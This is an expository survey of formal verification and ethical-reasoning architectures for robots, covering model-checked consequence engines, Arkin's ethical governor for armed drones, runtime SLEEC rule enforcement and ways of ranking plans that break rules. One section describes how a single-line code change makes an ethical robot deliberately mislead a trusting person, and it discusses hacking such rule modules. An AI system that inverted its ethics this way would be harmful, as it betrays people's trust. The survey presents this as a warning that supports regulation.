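Model checking can examine the software that makes decisions within a goal, which neither the walk-through nor the MEO does. It requires a model, which lists the system's possible states and the moves between them, and a property the system should have. Designers usually write the property in temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. In this notation, □p means that p is true now and always will be, and ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some point.

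For a simple property, the checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible move and records each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the moves that led there. This list, called a counterexample, shows the designers what went wrong.

In a toy model of the survey robot, the robot is either moving or stopped and a diver is either near or far, which makes four states. The diver can come or go at every step. The robot stops if the diver was near at the previous step, and otherwise moves. A designer might want to prove

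□(near → stopped),

which means that the robot is always stopped when a diver is near. The checker finds a counterexample in one move: the diver arrives while the robot is moving, and the robot does not react until the next step. A weaker property,

□(near → ◇stopped),

does hold. It means that whenever a diver is near, the robot stops sooner or later, which is little comfort to the diver. To get the stronger property, the designer can add a third distance, "approaching", and make the robot stop there. This works as long as divers cannot skip that distance, and it is the same idea as the ten-metre margin in the survey robot's orders.

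The number of states grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a million, so designers have to simplify.

Some tools check a program directly, without a separate model of it. Java Pathfinder runs a Java program through all its possible paths. Its extension, Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), handles agents, which are programs that choose actions using stored beliefs and goals. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, and it may be wrong. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the benefit of AJPF is that it checks the code the agent will run, and does so in advance, which avoids slowing the robot down. The designers still have to supply a simplified version of the agent's surroundings.

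### Verifying a robot's ethical choice

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied AJPF to a consequence engine, a module that simulates the outcome of each possible action before the robot picks one. In the paper's scenario, a robot heads for a target while two people walk towards a hole. The engine puts the people's safety before the robot's, so the robot may leave its route to divert them.

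The original engine was a Python program that controlled small wheeled robots in a laboratory. AJPF needs Java code and a finite number of states, so the researchers rewrote the engine and replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The simulated robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers therefore verified a new program in a much simpler world, and the results do not apply to the code on the original robots.

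AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the second person. Dennis and colleagues then used AJPF to prove a narrower property for both people. If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, it will never come to believe that the person has fallen in.

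The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that the first person never fell into the hole and that the second fell in about 72% of the time. These figures are consistent with the proof. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever both people needed help, the hole left it no safe path to the second person, so the property held whatever the robot did. Anyone told only that AJPF had proved the property for both people would be badly misled about the second person's chances.

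A second test removed the grid. The researchers gave the engine four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four together, and AJPF explored them all. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. Similar proofs covered the other outcomes.

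This second result is more useful because it doesn't depend on where the hole is or how people walk. It shows that the engine correctly applies its priorities to the predictions it receives. Those predictions come from a simulator, and the proof takes them as given.

### Proofs about robot rules since 2025

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used AJPF on a program that controlled a physical robot, a four-wheeled vehicle for inspecting nuclear sites. They added a safety agent with a single rule, which stops the robot immediately if an obstacle is within five centimetres. AJPF cannot handle explicit time limits, so they proved only that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent's code adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the stop command, so the proof would hold even if the brakes had failed.

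Benjumea and colleagues added a second proof in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The proof shows that a stop request replaces every movement command with zero speed, although it covers a model of the robot's Python code, not the code itself. They also moved obstacles into the robot's way in a laboratory, and it stopped every time, which is evidence about the sensors and wheels that the proofs could not provide.

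Other tools can check deadlines. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, applied them to SLEEC rules for a care robot. SLEEC rules cover the five kinds of norms in that title, and each has a trigger, a required response and possibly exceptions. Two of the robot's rules concern emergency calls:

- When a smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
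- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

The model checker FDR detected a conflict between the rules, though each looks reasonable alone. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The first rule requires a call by minute three, but the second forbids any call until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute.

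A different tool, which analyses all the rules together, found a worse problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not call for help when the person needs it most. The researchers limited the exception to responsive people, so the robot must now be able to tell whether someone is responsive. The MEO tries to capture this same link between rules and sensors.

The FDR method can also check a robot's design against its rules. In one example, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it deals with a fall, and FDR produces a counterexample in which the call comes after five minutes instead of four. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses the same kind of timed checking for a safety layer on a nuclear inspection robot.

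All these tools depend on a correct translation from English into logic, and even the word "unless" can be mistranslated. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Earlier researchers translated "p unless q" as "p or q". With two exceptions, this can produce either "p or q or r" or "(p or q) and (p or r)", which are not equivalent. If the user is undressed but calm, the English rule requires the robot to leave the curtains closed, but doing so violates the second formula. A model checker given that formula would therefore check the robot's behavior against the wrong rule.

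A checker also cannot establish that the rules cover everything that matters to people. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes asking academic experts whether a care robot's rules were complete and correct. One expert suggested refining the rule on greeting users to give them more autonomy.

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, model-check actions that they classify as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The results depend on that classification being correct. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, discuss the same dependence in their program, which compares actions by the ethical properties they violate. If the input wrongly labels a manipulative action as harmless, the program can choose that action even if its logic is correct.

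### Does Gödel's theorem rule out reasoning at the top level?

The naval researchers argue mathematically for putting a state machine at the top level. They compare the rules and facts in Phoenix to the axioms of a mathematical system, and cite Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to argue that nobody can, in general, prove such a system complete. They conclude that people cannot responsibly let a potentially lethal robot reason this way about its mission. Brutzman and colleagues claim more narrowly that nobody can, in general, prove that control software using predicate logic (the logic of "every" and "some") is correct for a given mission.

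Gödel's theorem does not support this conclusion. It applies to consistent systems that can express the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and whose axioms a computer could list. In any such system, some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved. The naval researchers mistakenly describe the theorem as showing that arithmetic cannot have any axiomatic basis. Arithmetic has well-known axioms, but they are incomplete.

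A mission also doesn't need every truth about numbers. The search-and-sample orders concern five goals, six constraints and one vehicle. Because the list is finite, "every constraint" means "constraint 1, constraint 2 and so on up to constraint 6", and a computer can check each one.

Undecidability is a better argument for the naval position. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every formula of predicate logic, whether it is valid. Similarly, no program can determine, for every Prolog program, whether it will eventually stop. This supports the words "in general" in the narrower claim, but it only rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, as Dennis and colleagues did for their consequence engine. The same limit applies to Java and Python, and the naval group's 14-line mission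 engine is itself written in Prolog.

Designers can also restrict the problem so that a program can always answer it. If a planner has finitely many yes-or-no facts and actions, it has finitely many states to search and will eventually find a plan or establish that none exists. Limiting the number of steps in a plan also works if there are finitely many actions and the planner can calculate their effects. Description logics, the family of logics behind OWL, restrict predicate logic for the same reason. The MEO is a set of rules and facts from which a program draws conclusions, so before launch the naval group uses the kind of reasoning that it considers unfit for controlling the mission. Decidable problems can still take too long to solve, especially for a robot at sea, which has less time than an operator ashore.

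The naval researchers also warn that contradictory rules can make a robot unpredictable, a fair concern given that the care robot had a conflict between just two rules. Software can find such conflicts before launch, but the officer who accepts responsibility for the mission also has to understand the orders. The officer can work out from 15 table entries what the robot will do next in each case, which would be much harder with 200 interacting rules. This is a good reason to keep the top level small, even if a computer could verify a larger one.

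## What does a separate ethical checker add?

Another way to keep mission orders short is to move the ethical rules into a separate module. The orders then describe the job and the module enforces the limits, so people can write, test and replace each independently. The drawback is that two programs now direct the same robot, and the designers have to decide what happens when the programs conflict.

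### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype ethical governor for armed robots. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running within set limits. Their governor filters the robot's commands and examines only the use of lethal force.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first gathers evidence. It converts sensor data, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence into short statements, such as "target is in the kill zone" (an area where the orders allow attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It then tests the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The prohibition that protects cultural property has the logical form

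TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetNearCulturalLandmark,

where ∧ means "and", and "discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If this formula is true, the governor blocks the attack.

An attack that breaks no prohibition still needs a positive reason. At least one active rule must oblige the robot to attack, such as a rule that requires it to engage enemy convoys. If F is the set of active prohibitions and O is the set of active obligations, then

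permitted(attack) → (every rule in F is false) ∧ (at least one rule in O is true).

Ordinary orders, by contrast, permit anything they do not prohibit. The governor's approach is safer if somebody forgets a rule. The robot holds its fire if an obligation is missing, and it still needs an obligation to attack even if a prohibition is missing. But an obligation as broad as the one about convoys removes much of this protection.

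The last step checks proportionality, the legal requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tests different release positions in its calculations. It discards any position that would break a prohibition and estimates the casualties and damage for the others. If even the best position would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon. If there are no weapons left to test, it blocks the attack.

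When the governor blocks an attack, the robot holds its fire and resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint stopped the attack, so that the planner or a human commander can look for another course. Weapons are an easy case for a veto because a robot can always refrain from firing. The survey robot in the bay has no such neutral option. If a current is carrying it towards a diver, stopping the propeller could cause the breach that the rule is meant to prevent.

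### A funeral, a convoy and a taxi

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft that could attack enemy forces in two zones. They programmed the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are inside a kill zone, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack altogether, and the rule about convoys requires it. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

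This second result depends heavily on a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military importance. The designers put the mission's targets at level two, where the table allows "low" collateral damage but not "medium", so a possible death in the taxi apparently counted as low. The designers describe the values as purely hypothetical, but a real governor would need a similar table, and whoever filled it in would be making the main moral decision.

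Both scenarios begin after the aircraft has correctly identified the enemy. Arkin and colleagues call it a major assumption that robots will be able to tell targets apart "despite the fog of war". In their design, the perception software attaches a certainty to each target. If this is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it may move to get a better look. The threshold doesn't help when the software assigns high certainty to a wrong identification. The demonstrations therefore show that the governor applies its rules correctly when its information is correct, but they provide no evidence about how often that would be the case.

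### Simulating each action before choosing

A veto can stop a robot from harming someone but cannot make it help. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory addressed this problem with the consequence engine, the module that Dennis and colleagues later model-checked. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot and a person both heading for a hole. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible actions and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

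| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot then chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is less dangerous for the person than a fall. A governor with the rule "never collide with a person" would block the only action that could prevent the fall.

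When safety is the only concern, Winfield's approach is closer to a governor. Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes a version in which the robot blocks every action that the simulation shows to be unsafe, and its usual controller chooses among the rest.

Simulation takes time, which limits how many actions the robot can consider. In the laboratory version, the engine ran every half second and simulated each action ten seconds ahead. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half second, enough for 30 actions. The researchers used a grid of 30 points the robot could drive to. The small wheeled robot was not powerful enough to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it over WiFi, while a tracking system in the room supplied everyone's positions. A submerged robot would have to do all of this on board, with much less reliable information about where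 everyone is.

### One endangered robot, then two

Winfield and colleagues used a virtual hole 60 centimetres square and, in place of the person, a second robot that could not detect the hole. When the ethical robot was alone, it drove around the hole to its destination in every run. When the second robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route and drove close enough to trigger the other robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away. This worked in every run, but a person might not swerve so predictably.

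The researchers then added a third robot, so that two robots, equally far from the hole, were heading towards it. Winfield reported the results of 33 runs in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014).

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

There was time to rescue at least one robot, yet the ethical robot rescued neither in 14 runs, or 42%. Videos showed that it failed because it started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one and ran out of time. Winfield called this dithering. The robot could dither because its engine started afresh every half second and gave no weight to a rescue already in progress.

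Even the 19 successful runs depended partly on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same time or place, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other, which broke the tie. With a more precise set-up, the robot would presumably have made fewer rescues.

The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save. But the dithering is an ordinary control problem, and a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" would probably fix much of it. The rule would favour whoever the robot detected first, but few ethicists would object if the alternative was to save nobody.

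### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield developed the engine into an ethical layer, which designers could add to any robot with the usual three layers of control. They argue that keeping it separate would let different robots use the same layer, let engineers verify it without analysing the rest of the software, and let one robot carry several versions for different users or situations. The layer also has all the data behind each of its decisions, which would help an investigator after an accident.

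They tested it on humanoid robots in an arena with two marked positions, one of them dangerous. A second humanoid again took the place of a person. About once a second, the layer inferred from the direction of the "person's" gaze which position it was walking to. It then simulated up to five destinations for the ethical robot, which were the two marked positions and three points along the person's path. If d is the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous position, each of the two gets the safety score

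q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous position itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. The layer treats the person as in danger if the score is 0.75 or lower, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres. In the 2016 version, it combined the scores like this:

- If the person is safe and has given no order, add the robot's score to the person's.
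- In all other cases, use only the person's score.

The layer took over only if the best action scored more than 0.2 above the worst. This rule indirectly makes the robot obey orders. Suppose the person stands still in a safe place and orders the robot to go to the dangerous position. Only the person's score then counts, and it is the same whatever the robot does, so the layer does not intervene and the robot goes into danger as ordered.

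In four experiments, the robot behaved as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require. It avoided danger when nothing else was at stake, accepted danger when ordered to, and approached danger to block the path of a person walking into it. When it also had an order to go elsewhere, it stopped the person first and then carried out the order.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) changed the condition for intervening so that the best action had to score at least 0.2 higher than the second best. This stopped the robot from switching between actions over tiny differences. It would not solve the problem of two people in equal danger, because if the two rescues had the same score, the layer would leave the robot on its original course.

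The 2016 version also had trouble when two people needed rescuing. Vanderelst and Winfield sent two "people" towards two dangerous positions at different speeds and expected the robot to save the one nearest to danger first. It consistently went to the slower one, who was further from danger. The layer added up the two people's scores but looked only one action ahead, so it presumably favoured the rescue that left someone furthest from danger. The designers had not foreseen this result and concluded that such layers need formal verification. Verification would catch this problem only if someone had specified "save the person nearest to danger first" as a property to check.

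### From veto to initiative

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield described the robot as an "ethical zombie" that had to follow harm-minimising rules fixed in its code and could not justify its decisions afterwards.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that an ethical layer that only approves or rejects the controller's proposals is not enough, since the controller may never propose a rescue. The earlier Bristol robots avoided this problem by constantly considering a wide range of actions, which is practical only in a simple arena. In the new design, the layer first simulates the controller's proposals. If every proposal leaves the person too close to danger, a planner inside the layer adds three points where the robot could intercept the person, and the layer simulates those too.

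The researchers also replaced the combined score with explicit logical rules, which they model-checked for cases where the robot chooses between two tasks or among three. A recorder timestamps and stores the positions, options, scores and reasoning at each step, so an investigator can reconstruct why the robot acted as it did.

Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration run for each of five settings. In the basic rescue, the simulation misjudged the walking times, so the robot reached the other robot from the side instead of the front, but still stopped it. In another setting, the researchers added a preference for places where the robot could arrive early and wait, and it then met the other robot directly on its path. The waiting time made up for prediction errors, much as the ten-metre margin does for the survey robot. The main weakness is the planner, which relies on a rule of thumb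 that the researchers wrote for this arena. They acknowledge that it does not generalise well.

### Can someone reverse the ethics?

A layer that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this by changing one line of an ethical robot's code. The robot took part in a game in which a "person", again played by a robot, had to choose between two buttons. Only the ethical robot had information about which was correct. It scored each possible action by the expected result for the person, q_h, or for itself, q_e.

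| Score used | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| q_h | Pointed to the correct button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| q_e | Went to the correct button itself, ignoring the person |
| −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the correct one |

The last robot gained nothing from what it did. It used the person's trust only to make them lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical defence in which the robot checks its ethical rules against a secure server and shuts down if they do not match. They doubted that this would deter a determined manufacturer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. They still support building ethical robots, but warn that without such laws the work will increase the risks. Winfield later added, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), that rules in a few lines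 of code are a single point of vulnerability. Any robot can be hacked, but the consequences could be worse for a robot with such rules.

The experiments show that somebody who can edit the code can easily make the change, but they did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to get that access. The risk also depends on the design. Disabling Arkin's governor leaves the original armed robot without its restraint, whereas reversing the score in an ethical layer makes the robot search for the most harmful action. A module that can initiate actions therefore needs stronger protection than one that can only block them.

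This is a weaker argument against keeping the rules separate. A few lines of code are easy to corrupt but also easy to inspect, and spreading the rules throughout the software would make tampering harder to find. As a modest safeguard, Arkin and colleagues require "two-key permission" to change the governor's rules on the laws of war, which presumably means that no one person can change them alone.

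### Rules with exceptions

The newest of these designs, SLEEC@run.time, lets people change the rules while the robot is working. It comes from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which applies it to a care robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. Its SLEEC rules have this form:

IF C₀ THEN O₀
UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁
UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂

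Each C is a condition and each O is an obligation. If only C₀ is true, the robot must do O₀. If C₀ and C₁ are true but C₂ is not, it must do O₁, and if all three are true, it must do O₂. One of the robot's nine rules applies during training sessions.

| Condition | Obligation |
|---|---|
| If the patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage the patient |
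| Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask the patient on a screen how to continue |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Announce that the session is suspended and alert a nurse |

The order of the exceptions matters because each applies only if all the earlier ones do too. Suppose a patient finishes every repetition and then has chest pain. The first exception is false, so under the rule, the robot shows the next exercise without checking the last exception. The designers chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who only lacked motivation, and they say that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe problems. This division is defensible, but a nurse who read the rule quickly would probably assume that the robot always calls for help when a patient is in pain.

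### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

SLEEC@run.time runs alongside the robot's software in a loop with four stages. The monitoring stage turns sensor readings into the conditions that appear in the rules. For example, a temperature of 26 °C or more makes "the room is too warm" true. When a condition changes, the analysis stage checks which rules apply, and the planning stage produces the resulting obligations. The execution stage turns these into tasks for the robot, which carries them out instead of what it had planned.

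The rules are in their own file, which a separate server runs. When experts add or remove a rule, software translates the revised rules into a formal model and checks them for conflicts, and the system uploads the new model to the server. The robot's software and the rest of the loop don't have to change. Rules can also have a scope, such as mealtimes or training sessions, so that they apply only where they make sense.

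The developers tested the system with 750 random combinations of conditions. A small wheeled robot ran a program that supplied these conditions in place of real sensor readings, while most of the enforcement software ran on a workstation. The system returned the obligations the rules required in every case. Each response took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. At one metre per second, the survey robot would travel about eight centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so the delay would hardly matter. Evaluating the rules accounted for less than two milliseconds of the delay, and most of the rest went on passing messages and updating records.

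In a further 5,500 tests with artificial rules, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It generally stayed below 300 milliseconds for up to about 300 clauses, far more than the care robot's 23.

The results for logic and speed are good, but the tests bypassed perception completely. A robot that mistakes a resting patient for an injured one will still follow the wrong clause. The developers also tried the exercise rule on a humanoid robot, which showed exercises and asked the user how to continue. They describe this trial as a proof of concept.

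Two limits matter for robots on missions. First, the rules can include delays and deadlines, but the humanoid prototype does not yet implement them, so it cannot follow the rule to wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes or else alert a nurse. Second, the obligations are fixed in advance and do not yet interact with the robot's planner. If the survey robot had the rule "if a diver is near, stop", the system could make it stop but could not get a route from the planner that avoids the diver. The planner also could not check in advance whether a route would trigger the rule. The developers list this interaction as future work, although Arkin's governor already included a request to replan in 2009.

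### Timing, blocked actions and control of the rules

| Design | When it checks | What the robot does after a block | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | When the controller proposes an attack | Holds its fire, resumes the mission and may replan | Operators for each mission; two-key permission for the laws of war |
| Consequence engine and ethical layer | Once or twice a second, before the robot commits to an action | Takes the action with the best predicted outcome | Programmers, by editing the code |
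| SLEEC@run.time | When a monitored condition changes | Carries out the obligation in the rule instead of its planned task | Experts write the rules; an administrator manages the system that uploads them, even during operation |

The consequence engine and the ethical layer give the earliest warning because they simulate what will happen next. The warning helps only if the prediction is right, and it is easy to predict the path of a person who walks in a straight line across an empty arena. SLEEC@run.time makes no predictions, so it avoids prediction errors, but it reacts only once a condition is true. Its rule for a nearby diver would therefore need to count the diver as "near" while they are still some distance away.

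The designs also differ in how much the robot's ordinary software has to contribute. The governor can refuse an attack without any information about the rest of the mission, but it relies on the planner to find a better alternative. The later ethical layer looks for an alternative itself, but it may have no information about the battery or the unfinished survey, so a rescue that makes sense for the next ten seconds could leave the robot unable to get home. The naval mission orders handle this better because they specify where the robot should go after each violation.

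Changing rules during a mission is most useful where people are nearby and their preferences vary. A patient who dislikes encouragement can have a quieter robot the same afternoon. However, all 750 tests used the same nine rules, so they provide little evidence about what happens if somebody removes a rule while the robot is carrying it out. The academics who reviewed the rules all worked in fields related to computer science, not nursing.

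For a submerged robot, the advantage is smaller still. Nobody can upload a rule without a working link, and a link that accepts new rules from the operator could also accept them from an intruder. Even authorised changes are a problem, because if a colleague replaces a rule two days after launch, the robot no longer follows the orders the responsible officer approved.

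## What should the robot do when every plan breaks a rule?

A yes-or-no check gives no guidance when the answer is no for every plan. Suppose a strong current is carrying the survey robot towards a diver, and the robot has time for only one of these plans:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Drift: stop the propeller | The robot hits and injures the diver |
| Reef: turn left | The robot enters a marine reserve and breaks some coral, but finishes the survey |
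| Mooring: turn right | The robot hits a mooring post, which damages both and ends the survey |

The operator has rules against injuring people, entering the reserve, and damaging property or the robot. An ethical governor would block all three plans. With no approved command, the robot would drift, which is the worst result in the table. The violation branch in naval mission orders would not help, because it changes the robot's next goal and the robot would still have to get past the diver to reach it. A SLEEC rule with the right exception would work, but its authors would have had to think of this case in advance.

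*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes norms, which are conditions a robot either meets or breaks, from values, which it can promote to different degrees. In that scheme, priorities or overriding rules settle conflicts between norms, and a person generally decides if neither applies. A submerged robot usually can't ask anyone, so it needs a way to compare plans that break rules by itself.

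### Ranking the violations

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes ETHAN, an aircraft system whose planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it would break. When every plan breaks at least one, ETHAN ranks the plans and picks the least unethical. This ranking is a fallback for exceptional situations. The designers assume that testing or verification has already made the aircraft's ordinary behaviour ethical.

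Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the definitions. A principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles in order of seriousness, with ties allowed. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives the rule for comparing plans. Plan P is worse than plan Q if any of these is true:

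- P breaks a principle and Q breaks none.
- Leaving aside the principles that both plans break, the worst one P breaks is more serious than the worst one Q breaks.
- Those worst principles are equally serious, but P breaks more principles than Q.

In the worked example, an uncrewed aircraft has three plans.

| Plan | Harm |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damages the aircraft and airport hardware |
| Turn right | Damages the aircraft and risks hitting people |
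| Continue | Risks hitting a crewed aircraft |

The aircraft turns left. Both turns would damage the aircraft, but the left turn would otherwise damage only hardware, while the right turn would hit people, which is more serious. Turning left is also better than continuing, even though it breaks two principles instead of one, because neither violation is as serious as hitting a crewed aircraft. This choice doesn't require deciding whether people on the ground matter more than people in the other aircraft, but it would if the left turn were unavailable.

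The researchers model-checked the agent in several ways. In one test they tried every combination of broken principles. In another they used a fixed set of emergency landing plans and varied which ones were available. The aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available. Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the proof shows the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

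The labels are coarse. Landing on an empty road and landing in a field under power lines both broke only the principle about property, so the agent had no basis for choosing between them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone can get the same label as a near certainty. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher wrote that researchers did not yet understand how to attach severity and uncertainty, among other things, to such labels.

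This kind of ranking is lexicographic, like alphabetical order. Plans are compared on the most serious principle first, and on lesser ones only if there is a tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the idea to driving. When a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, a car cannot both make progress and stay inside the lane markings. The planner combines all the violations into one number, with the most serious rule in the leading digits, so that standard optimisation software can find the least bad manoeuvre. Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a manoeuvre breaks a rule, which makes it less coarse than a label.

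Suppose the survey robot's operator ranks injuring people as the most serious violation, then entering the reserve, then damaging property or the robot. Under the 2016 rule, the robot chooses Mooring, which breaks two principles, over Reef, which breaks only one, because no amount of property damage can outweigh entering the reserve.

### Testing a whole plan against a moral theory

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) test plans against several moral principles instead of using one ranking. They judge whole plans because a step can look bad by itself and still be necessary for a good result. They assign each action and each fact a moral value u, which is negative for bad ones. A plan consists of actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ and ends in state sₙ, whose value u(sₙ) is the sum of the values of its facts.

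| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-based (deontological) | u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′ | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Every bad fact in sₙ would remain whichever actions the robot left out | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any of the bad facts in sₙ | PSPACE-complete |
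| Do no instrumental harm | No bad fact in sₙ is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets the five conditions below | co-NP-complete |

The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, permits a plan to cause some harm as a side effect. The plan must pass the duty-based test, its goal must include something good and nothing bad, no harm may be a means to the goal, and the final state must have a positive total value. To find out whether a harm is a means, the checker deletes that effect from one or more actions and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, the harm was a means.

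Lindner and colleagues illustrate the principles with two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. Pulling the lever leaves five alive and one dead, worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 5 = −4. In the second, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The totals are the same, but the push is bad in itself and the man's death is a means of stopping the tram. Double effect therefore permits pulling the lever but forbids the push, and only the utilitarian principle permits both.

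The last column of the table matters for a robot with little time. The duty-based test looks at each action once. To test for avoidable harm, a checker may have to try leaving out every combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations. No known method does this quickly for every plan. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, because the checker may have to search through every other plan the robot could have made. But these are worst cases, and a robot with three short plans could test them all quickly.

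For the survey robot, suppose an uninjured diver is worth 10 and an injured one −10, broken coral −2, damage to the robot −3 and damage to the post −1. Drift's final state is then worth −10, Reef's 8 and Mooring's 6. Suppose also that entering the reserve is wrong in itself, that the other actions are neutral, and that the goal is an uninjured diver.

The utilitarian principle permits only Reef, and double effect permits only Mooring. Do no harm permits only Drift, because the current would carry the robot into the diver even if the robot did nothing, and doing nothing always passes that test. The Asimovian principle also forbids harm through inaction, but then all three plans fail because each leads to a harm that another plan would have avoided, so the robot again has no permitted plan.

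Lindner and colleagues consider the 2016 ranking consequentialist, even though it is framed in terms of principles, because it orders plans by their results. They also point out that it does not distinguish causing harm from using harm as a means. A policy could include a principle against using harm as a means, but the planner would need something like the deletion test to identify which plans do so.

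### Values that apply over time

A robot that crosses the reserve may finish in the same state as one that went around it, so the final state may not show whether the robot broke the rule. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) solves this by stating values in temporal logic, so that a value covers the whole history of a plan. In its notation, G means "always" and F means "at some point" (often written as □ and ◇ in model checkers). The survey robot's rule about the reserve becomes G¬in_reserve, and its task becomes F mapped.

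A moral conflict occurs when no plan of any length satisfies all the agent's values, so the agent has to give some of them up. Grandi and colleagues sort values into priority levels and compare plans from the top level down. Within a level, one version of their method prefers a plan only if it satisfies every value the alternative satisfies and at least one more, which leaves some plans incomparable. The other version counts the values each plan satisfies and prefers the plan that satisfies more of them.

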